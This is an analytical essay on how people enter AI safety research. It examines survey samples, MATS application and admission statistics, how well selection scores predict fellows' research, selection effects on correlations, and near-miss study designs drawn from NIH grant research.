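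Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. In the other sample, most people were over 30, and the ratio was about two to one.

One reader doubted that most people would call the first group alignment researchers. The reader had started the questionnaire but gave up because it was long and full of compulsory questions that didn't interest them. They speculated that busy senior people would do the same, especially since few would know the company, and that the remaining respondents would be junior, loosely attached to the field and often not fully employed in it. They also speculated that respondents who said they led organisations would mostly lead small, informal ones.

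Berg and colleagues replied that the reader's experience did not show who had answered. About 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work, and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Respondents named about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes, so the donation was worth $160 an hour, which they thought would appeal even to people whose time is valuable.

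This reply shows that the sample included real researchers, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. The list includes any organisation with at least one respondent, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic supplied one respondent or twenty. Google DeepMind, one of the largest employers in the field, isn't on it, although some respondents didn't say where they worked. Respondents who reported funding could have had a salary or a grant for a few months. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, so the sample was fairly junior.

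Of the 93 alignment respondents whose choices Berg and colleagues published, 37 gave their $40 donation to AI Safety Camp and 26 to MATS. Two-thirds thus picked one of two programmes that train newcomers, as we would expect if many of them had recently attended those programmes. The choices could also reflect need, because the camp was having trouble raising money. On balance, the reader was probably right about the direction of the bias and overstated its size.

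Nobody knows how many people saw the posts, so the survey has no proper response rate. If there were about 500 technical researchers in early 2024, between McAleese's estimates of 300 for 2022 and 600 for 2025, the 125 replies would represent roughly a quarter of the field. About 90% of respondents were men, so the true share of men could again be anywhere from 22.5%, if none of the people who didn't reply were men, to 97.5%, if all of them were.

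Nobody thinks women were a majority, but that belief rests on evidence from outside the survey. MATS, for example, puts the share of men in software engineering and physics at about 80%. The true share of men in technical AI safety research may well have been closer to 80% than to 90%. It was probably lower still for AI safety as a whole, which includes governance, an area the questionnaire left out. Among 719 applicants to MATS's 2024 rounds, interest in governance skewed most towards women and interest in interpretability skewed most towards men.

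Berg and colleagues found that women were slightly less likely than men to think that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering. But men outnumbered women nine to one in the sample of 125, so the comparison depends on only about a dozen women, which is probably too few to be reliable.

### Rejected applicants who tried again

Rejected applicants usually disappear from a programme's records unless they apply again. In the summer 2026 round, 569 of MATS's roughly 2,200 applicants (26%) said they had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares them with the other applicants.

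| Group | Applicants | On a mentor's list | Share | Average central score, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning, all | 567 | 86 | 15.2% | 1.93 |
| First-time, all | 1,633 | 102 | 6.2% | 1.51 |
| Returning, at the mentor stage | 278 | 72 | 25.9% | 2.51 |
| First-time, at the mentor stage | 513 | 75 | 14.6% | 2.44 |

Returning applicants were about two and a half times as likely as first-time applicants to be on a mentor's list. But first-time applicants still made up 54% of the people on those lists, because so many more of them applied. An interviewer who spoke only to successful applicants could easily conclude that people generally get in on the first attempt or not at all.

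Returning applicants to MATS were 1.6 times as likely as first-time applicants to reach the mentor stage and, once there, 1.8 times as likely to make a mentor's list. The mentors' decisions therefore contributed at least as much to the gap as the earlier stages did, although MATS attributes most of it to those stages and concludes that mentors didn't see the two groups very differently. The two groups had almost the same average central score by the mentor stage, so those scores don't explain the mentors' preference. Perhaps some returning applicants had met mentors in the meantime, or had learned how to choose suitable streams.

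The table doesn't show that rejection makes people better, because those who apply again are probably the ones who came close the first time, or who have since published something or found a mentor. They may also have learned how to fill in the form. The form asked only whether someone had applied before, so MATS can't distinguish people who narrowly missed a place from those who failed the first screen, and the group may include a few former fellows. MATS recommends recording each returning applicant's earlier cohort and result in future.

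MATS received about 4,800 completed applications in its four previous rounds and rejected the great majority. Some people applied several times, so there were fewer applicants than applications, but the 569 who returned are still probably well under half of those rejected. The others may have found jobs, joined different programmes, stayed at university or lost interest, but the application records don't show which.

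### People who gave up, left or never got in

No AI safety fellowship seems to have published a follow-up of the people it rejected. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found none, even though programmes typically score their applicants and keep their contact details. One reader of the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to report what they were doing now. Someone at MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had done detailed internal studies of MATS's impact but had never released them. It isn't clear whether those studies followed rejected applicants.

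Following up with rejected applicants could be informative because many of them are probably quite similar to those who got in. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that the difference between those accepted and rejected can be small. If so, many rejected applicants probably reached the field by other routes, as Kidd did.

Research funders elsewhere have traced applicants they turned down. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* uses Dutch Research Council records to compare postdoctoral researchers who won a grant to work abroad with applicants who didn't. The unsuccessful applicants were just as likely to continue in academia, which suggests that they found other ways to carry on. But they already had doctorates and a recognised profession. Someone trying to enter AI safety from a software job,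 with savings running out, might be much more likely to stop after one rejection.

There is a little more evidence about people who got into a programme and went no further. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* combined a survey with a search for what participants did later, and estimated that 5–10% of them plausibly became AI safety researchers. The rest did not, as far as the assessors could detect, and interviewing only working researchers about their first projects would leave them out.

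The contrast with MATS, where about three-quarters of alumni work in the field, doesn't show that the camp is worse. Many of the camp's part-time participants may have found out, without much commitment, that they didn't like research. The person from MATS thought the camp had commissioned its outside assessment because fundraising had gone badly, whereas better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. If that is right, the programmes with published outside assessments are unrepresentative.

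First-person accounts of giving up are scarce, and most come from people who had already succeeded at something. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent had spent years applying for safety jobs and had begun to doubt that getting one would do much good. Another came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and wondered whether this was "a realization for the better". A third probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the fellowship, and was less than 70% sure that the change was good. All three had won places on a selective programme and were still willing to answer its questions. People who never won a place hardly appear in the surveys.

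Even less is known about researchers who worked in AI safety for some years and then left. No survey seems to have asked a sample of them why they left or what they do now. MATS's figures imply that about a quarter of its alumni work on something other than AI safety, but MATS hasn't published a breakdown of their jobs. Some may be in ordinary machine learning or teaching, and a few presumably do work that would count as safety under a wider definition.

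Headcounts don't show departures either. McAleese's total rose by about 700 between 2022 and 2025. That could mean that many people joined and nobody left, or that about 1,000 joined and 100 left each year. In the second case, newcomers would have been a good deal less likely to still be in the field a few years later.

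## Whether degrees and fellowships cause the careers that follow

About three-quarters of MATS alumni work in AI safety, but that doesn't show that MATS caused them to. MATS makes offers to about one applicant in seventeen, so it may be choosing people who would have entered the field anyway. The same doubt applies to doctorates. Most of the evidence is about the related question of how well selectors can predict who will do well.

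### Training, certification and selection

A fellowship could lead to a successful career by teaching the fellow something. It could also certify an ability the fellow already had, so that employers notice it. Or it could select people who would have succeeded without it.

The three explanations predict different things, but all of them can be partly true of one person. Marius Hobbhahn had several years of training in machine learning when he arrived at MATS, and while there he worked out a research agenda, gained colleagues and added a well-known program to his résumé.

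| Comparison | Training | Certification | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: all fellows against all rejected applicants | Fellows get more | Fellows get more | Fellows get more |
| Jobs: fellows against equally strong applicants without a place | Fellows get more | Fellows get more | No difference |
| Quality of work: the same two groups, graded by someone who doesn't know who was a fellow | Fellows do better | No difference | No difference |

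The top row shows the comparison people usually have in mind, but it can't separate the explanations. The comparisons in the other two rows require a group of equally strong people who missed out on the degree or fellowship.

Certification can still be useful if employers can't easily judge newcomers, because a programme that sorts them well saves everyone time and gets good people hired sooner. But a good one-day test might then provide much of the same benefit as a three-month programme in Berkeley.

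Researchers could also compare people who finish doctorates with students who leave shortly before finishing, who have most of the training but no certificate. William Saunders left his doctorate without writing a thesis and later joined OpenAI's alignment team, so the certificate evidently wasn't essential for him. Nobody has collected enough such cases in AI safety to say more.

### How well applications predict what comes later

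MATS's central score for the summer 2026 cohort predicted fairly well which applicants its mentors would want. The score's AUC was 0.82 across all empirical applicants but only 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The breakdown in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows why the two figures differ. The last column divides the share of applicants whom mentors listed by the share who reached them.

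| Central score | Applicants | Reached the mentors | On a mentor's list | On a list, among those who reached the mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 16% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 30% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Third fifth | 337 | 31% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 58% | 8.4% | 15% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

In the whole pool, applicants with scores in the highest fifth were about 30 times as likely to be on a list as those in the lowest fifth. Among people the mentors considered, they were only about five times as likely. Much of the larger gap arose because low scores had kept applicants from reaching the mentors.

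To assess how well fellows do research, as opposed to whether they are chosen, MATS has mentors' ratings from earlier cohorts. Each rating is the average of four marks, for skill in the field, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", which presumably means how far the fellow shares the programme's aims. The four marks mostly rise and fall together, and MATS suspects a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow gives high marks for everything.

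The clearest example of a failed predictor is a timed programming test from the company CodeSignal. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test predicted admission in all three cohorts studied but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. MATS also tried to predict the ratings from a larger set of application data, including education, the coding test and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores. The table combines the results. If application data determined the ratings completely, the share of variance explained would be 100%.

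| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and ratings (correlation) | Variance in ratings explained by application data | The same, adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% (57 fellows) | About 0% |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% (67 fellows) | 23% |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% (55 fellows) | 12% |

MATS summarises the variance explained as less than 25%, but its own figures are at least 25% in two of the three cohorts. The summary may still be closer to the truth than the figures, because a regression on random numbers also "explains" some variance. On average, that share is the number of predictors divided by one less than the number of people. MATS seems to have used five predictors in cohort 7.0 and nine in the others, so random numbers would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17%. The last column applies the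 standard correction for this.

The results for publications have the same weakness. MATS reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting which fellows publish after the programme, but it tested each model on the same people used to build it. The cohort with the highest figure had 21 fellows in this analysis, ten of whom had published. A model with nine predictors can separate 21 people that well by chance. MATS expects lower figures on new fellows.

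Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a stream at MATS and gave its applicants a five-hour research engineering task that MATS hadn't designed. Among the 87 people who finished it, the central score had a correlation of 0.05 with their results, according to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* The correlation was 0.15 for both the score's software component and the separate coding test, and −0.17 for the score's mathematics component. With so few people, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

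All the ratings and nearly all the test results come from people who had already passed a strict selection, so weak correlations among them don't show that applications contain almost no information about who will be a good researcher. MATS partly draws that conclusion when it recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight.

### What selection does to a correlation

Suppose a test has a correlation of R with later performance among all applicants, and both are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The test then accounts for R² of the variance in performance, and everything else accounts for 1 − R².

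Now a programme admits only people with high scores. Their scores are closer together, with a spread of u instead of 1. The part of the variance that comes from the test shrinks to R²u², while the part that comes from everything else stays the same. The correlation among the people admitted is the square root of the test's share of the new total:

r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

Fellows selected by a test have a narrower range of scores than applicants, which weakens the correlation between scores and later outcomes among fellows. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the correlation among applicants is 0.5, which would be very good for a selection test, and the standard deviation of fellows' scores is 0.4 times that of applicants' scores, then the correlation among fellows is 0.2 / √0.79, or about 0.22. The test explains 25% of the variance in outcomes among applicants and only 5% among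 fellows, but it is still just as useful for choosing among applicants.

A correlation of 0.22 is also hard to detect. With about 65 fellows, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.25 in either direction, so a programme with an excellent test would often find no clear correlation in a single cohort.

MATS hasn't published the spread of scores among applicants and fellows, so 0.4 is only an illustration. But selection did narrow the spread to some extent. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 40% of accepted applicants had the maximum score on the coding test, compared with 15% of all applicants.

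But range restriction doesn't fully explain the coding test results. Under the formula, it can shrink a positive correlation but can't make it negative. The correlation averages about −0.09 across the three cohorts, weighted by size, and with 198 fellows the margin of error is roughly 0.14 either way. A true value of 0.22 among fellows would be well outside that range. Either the test predicts research poorly, or some other effect of selection is lowering the correlation.

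### When two strengths look opposed

The formula assumes that a programme selects only on the test. MATS also considered other strengths, so an applicant with a weak coding score could still get in. This alone can make a skill seem unhelpful when it is useful.

A hypothetical programme has 400 applicants. Half are strong at coding and, independently, half are strong at research, so 100 have both strengths, 100 have only coding, 100 have only research and 100 have neither. The programme admits everyone with at least one strength. Strong coding adds one point to a fellow's later rating, and strong research adds two.

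| Coding | Research | People | Admitted? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 100 | Yes | 3 |
| Strong | Weak | 100 | Yes | 1 |
| Weak | Strong | 100 | Yes | 2 |
| Weak | Weak | 100 | No | Would have been 0 |

Strong coders would average 2 and weak coders 1 among all applicants, but both groups average 2 among those admitted. The programme's records therefore show no benefit from coding ability, even though it adds a full point for every person in the example.

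This happens because every weak coder who got in was strong at research, while only half the strong coders were. Among the 300 people admitted, the two strengths are correlated at −0.5, although they were unrelated among applicants. If research were worth three points instead of two, strong coders would average 2.5 points and weak coders 3, and the programme might conclude that coding ability does harm.

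The MATS ratings show a pattern of this kind. The coding test's correlation with mission alignment was −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts, the most consistently negative of the four marks. Perhaps MATS accepted lower coding scores from people who were strongly committed to AI safety, and less commitment from excellent programmers. Or strong programmers may be less committed to begin with. MATS could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether coding scores and commitment are also negatively correlated among all applicants.

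So the ratings are poor evidence against the coding test, and they don't support it either. To find out how well a test predicts performance, a programme would have to admit some people with low scores and see how they did, but few mentors would volunteer to take them on.

### Medical scientists and a student fellowship

Larger selection studies in other fields have the same difficulty. American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors who also do research, receive about 1,800 applicants a year for around 700 places. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether grades, admission test scores, years between college and medical school, and a few personal characteristics predicted how quickly 4,659 alumni of 80 such programmes finished or whether they ended up in research jobs.

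None of the figures, alone or in combination, was useful for judging an individual. Some average differences were statistically significant because the sample was so large, but the groups overlapped heavily. Brass and colleagues found the same when they compared people in the top and bottom fifths. A second dataset of 593 graduates of two programmes included the admissions committees' own scores.

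A small sample could explain the MATS results, but not the results of this study, which had a sample of 4,659. Selection was also milder than at MATS, with nearly 40% of applicants starting a programme. But the alumni had all been admitted and graduated, and Brass and colleagues limit their conclusion to the range of grades and scores among graduates. Their results suggest that committees gain little by preferring a 3.9 average to a 3.8, but don't show that someone with a 2.5 would do equally well.

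In a much smaller case, the effective altruism group at the London School of Economics had too many applicants for an introductory fellowship and rejected about 60% of them. It interviewed applicants in small groups, which discussed an article and a couple of problems while an organiser took notes. Scores from these interviews predicted how well fellows contributed to later discussions, but scores for altruism, open-mindedness, commitment and career prospects, all taken from written answers, didn't predict overall performance.

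The interview probably predicted performance because it closely resembled the fellowship. That fits with employers saying they prefer to see someone work. But the organisers had little data, and their best model explained 69% of the variance in performance, which seems unlikely to hold up in new data.

The group also compared accepted applicants with rejected ones. No large AI safety programme seems to have published such a comparison. Accepted applicants were 35% more likely to take part in the group's other activities, but the difference disappeared once the organisers allowed for application scores. It probably arose because the group had accepted people who were already keener, rather than because of the fellowship. The comparison covers only one term at one university, so it can't show whether fellowships change careers.

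### What fellows say would have happened otherwise

The usual way to estimate what would have happened to people without a programme (the counterfactual) is to ask them. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the fellowship. This presumably means 78% of those who had published alignment research, who made up 68% of respondents. People who saw only a small chance that they would have written nothing could also have answered "possibly".

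The other reported effects were smaller. Fourteen percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six. Only 8% said MATS had made the work much better.

When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what had helped them, they named skills and a stronger résumé about equally often. This could mean that training and certification both matter, but alumni aren't in a good position to know because they don't see the discussions that lead to their job offers.

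In winter 2023–24, fellows rated their own improvement at between 1.2 and 2 points out of ten on technical depth, breadth of knowledge, research taste and understanding of how their work might reduce risk. They reported the most improvement in breadth. But people generally improve at something they do full time for several months, so even accurate ratings wouldn't show how much the fellows would have learned elsewhere.

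MATS asked the same cohort, at the start of the programme, what they would most likely have been doing that winter without it.

| Most likely alternative | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

At least 37% of the fellows would have been doing alignment research even without the fellowship. One would have gone to the Astra fellowship or, if that hadn't existed either, returned to a doctorate. Others expected to take an ordinary software job or do similar research with less guidance.

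The true effect of MATS could be well above or below the 40 points or so left after subtracting this 37% from the roughly three-quarters of alumni who work in AI safety. The question was about only one winter. Some of the people taking classes or writing software would probably have entered the field a year or two later, and some of those doing independent research would have run out of money and stopped.

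Thirty percent of alumni in the survey also said they would have done MATS without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, who audited 17 talent programmes, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into the field, so the results MATS reports may reflect whom it selects rather than what it achieves. Her suspicion is fair, but the survey answer is ambiguous, because people also accept low pay for training they expect to be good, and the alumni answered after they knew how the programme had turned out.

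Ryan Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, including people who would have entered the field anyway. Jesse Hoogland thinks the research agenda he now works on, which began around his time at MATS, would probably have existed without the program, but at least a year later. A year is a large benefit if advanced AI may arrive within a few years. But speeding up careers is a different claim from the one a placement rate suggests, and testing it requires data on how long people take to find their first job.

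Grantmakers are more confident. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that surveys and many conversations show "large and predictable effects" of past programmes on people now in the field. Those surveys rely on the same kind of self-report. They are good evidence that people encountered the programmes at a time when these could have affected their careers, and the detailed stories make it hard to believe that none of the programmes mattered.

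A fellowship also affects people other than the fellow, so knowing exactly how it changed the fellow's career wouldn't show how much the field gained. If an alumnus takes a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have got, the field has gained nobody. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this. The benefit to the field is also reduced by the work that mentors would otherwise have done. About three-quarters of the winter 2023–24 mentors who answered said that mentoring took time from projects they were already working on.

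### Applicants just above and just below the line

Research funders can compare applicants who scored just above the cutoff for funding with those who scored just below it, which is a better method than asking people whether the funding helped. The two groups are almost the same, and which side of the cutoff an applicant lands on is largely luck, so any later difference between the groups is probably an effect of the funding.

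Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, used this method on applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1990 to 2005. They compared junior scientists whose scores fell within five points of the funding threshold, 561 just above it and 623 just below. The two groups didn't differ measurably on any of ten characteristics, including earlier papers and citations. Those above the threshold got grants worth $1.3 million on average over five years, while most of those below got nothing in that round.

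Being narrowly rejected raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 13 percentage points, among people who had spent years in training and already had a record of research.

In the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who stayed were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for people who had narrowly won a grant. The two groups published about the same number of papers each.

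This could easily be survivorship bias again. If the weakest of the rejected scientists gave up, the rest would look better even if rejection taught them nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore removed people from the winning group too, until both groups had lost the same share. They removed the winners with the most papers and the fewest hits, because this would raise the average of the remaining winners as much as possible. The near misses still had the higher average.

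That is a demanding test, because the winners who would have quit after a rejection can hardly all have been the ones whose later papers did worst. So something about the setback seems to have improved people's work. Wang and colleagues looked at changes of topic, institution and collaborators but couldn't find out what it was.

Some scientists below the line got funding and some above it didn't, because the score wasn't the only thing that counted. A comparison of those who were funded with those who weren't would let the luck back out and the funder's judgement back in. The solution is to compare everyone on each side of the line and then scale up the difference:

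Effect of funding = jump in the outcome at the line ÷ jump in the chance of funding at the line

If crossing the funding line raises the chance of a grant by 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80%, and raises the share of applicants still in research by 6 points, the estimated effect of a grant on staying in research is 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 points. The estimate from this method is that a near miss raised average citations per paper by 34%, which is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

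The grants kept people in the system but didn't improve their work. A fellowship that reports only how many alumni remain in the field would measure the first effect but not the second. The numbers may not hold for AI safety, where a rejected applicant may have no laboratory or salary to fall back on. The pattern varies even among established scientists. Dutch postdoctoral researchers who were turned down for a mobility grant were as likely as the winners to continue in academia.

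### Why no AI safety programme has done it yet

None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison of this kind, or results for any comparison group. ML4Good, which runs short courses in AI safety, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would aim to follow up applicants rejected from its next cohort. Christopher Clay, who collected the 647 fellows' profiles, had already asked in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* for collaborators to work on the question.

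Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes use records they already have. They would take the scores of past applicants near the cut-off and look up who was working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second outcome. Nobody would have to answer a survey. Programmes would need fresh consent from applicants or a documented legal basis for using their data this way.

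The method works only if selectors can't reliably tell apart the people near the cutoff, and there is some evidence that they can't. A senior researcher compared early and later ratings of the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings moved by 1.37 points out of ten (one standard deviation), and one of the two who turned out strongest had first been rated "below average". *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* also reports that its author was turned down for OpenAI internships in 2017 and 2018, both times without an interview.

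The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose 60% of narrowly rejected applicants end up in the field and a fellowship raises that to 70%. A study would need about 350 people on each side of the admission cutoff to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The NIH study had around 600 on each side. Most AI safety fellowships admit only a few dozen people at a time, so Thomas-Walters suggests that they pool their data.

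MATS is large enough to compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff without pooling data from other fellowships, but the cutoff on its central score is the wrong one to use. People who just pass it only get to apply to mentors, and perhaps one in ten of them gets an offer. If a fellowship raised someone's chance of working in the field by 30 percentage points, passing the cutoff would raise it by only three, and MATS would need thousands of applicants on each side to detect that difference.

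The MATS waiting list looks more promising. In summer 2026 it held 63 people whom mentors had wanted. Comparing the last person each mentor took with the first one they didn't would come close to the NIH design. With three cohorts a year and 63 people on each list, the lists would total about 380 people in two years, minus those who later got a place at MATS.

One programme organiser objected that a near-miss study would measure the wrong people, because a cohort may exist mainly for its best three members, who are far above the admission cutoff. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make more difference to those near the cutoff. Neither has data to support their view. A near-miss study would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the programme should exist.

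A lottery among strong applicants would give a clearer answer, and another reader of the audit suggested one. Kidd doubts that it would be worthwhile, because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and the results that matter most, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to people MATS has already turned down.

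Neither design would separate the effect of training from the effect of certification, because people who narrowly get in receive both. To separate them, someone would have to judge applicants' work without knowing who had been a fellow. A year later, applicants on both sides of the admission cutoff could take a new version of the five-hour task that Anthropic and OpenAI already use.
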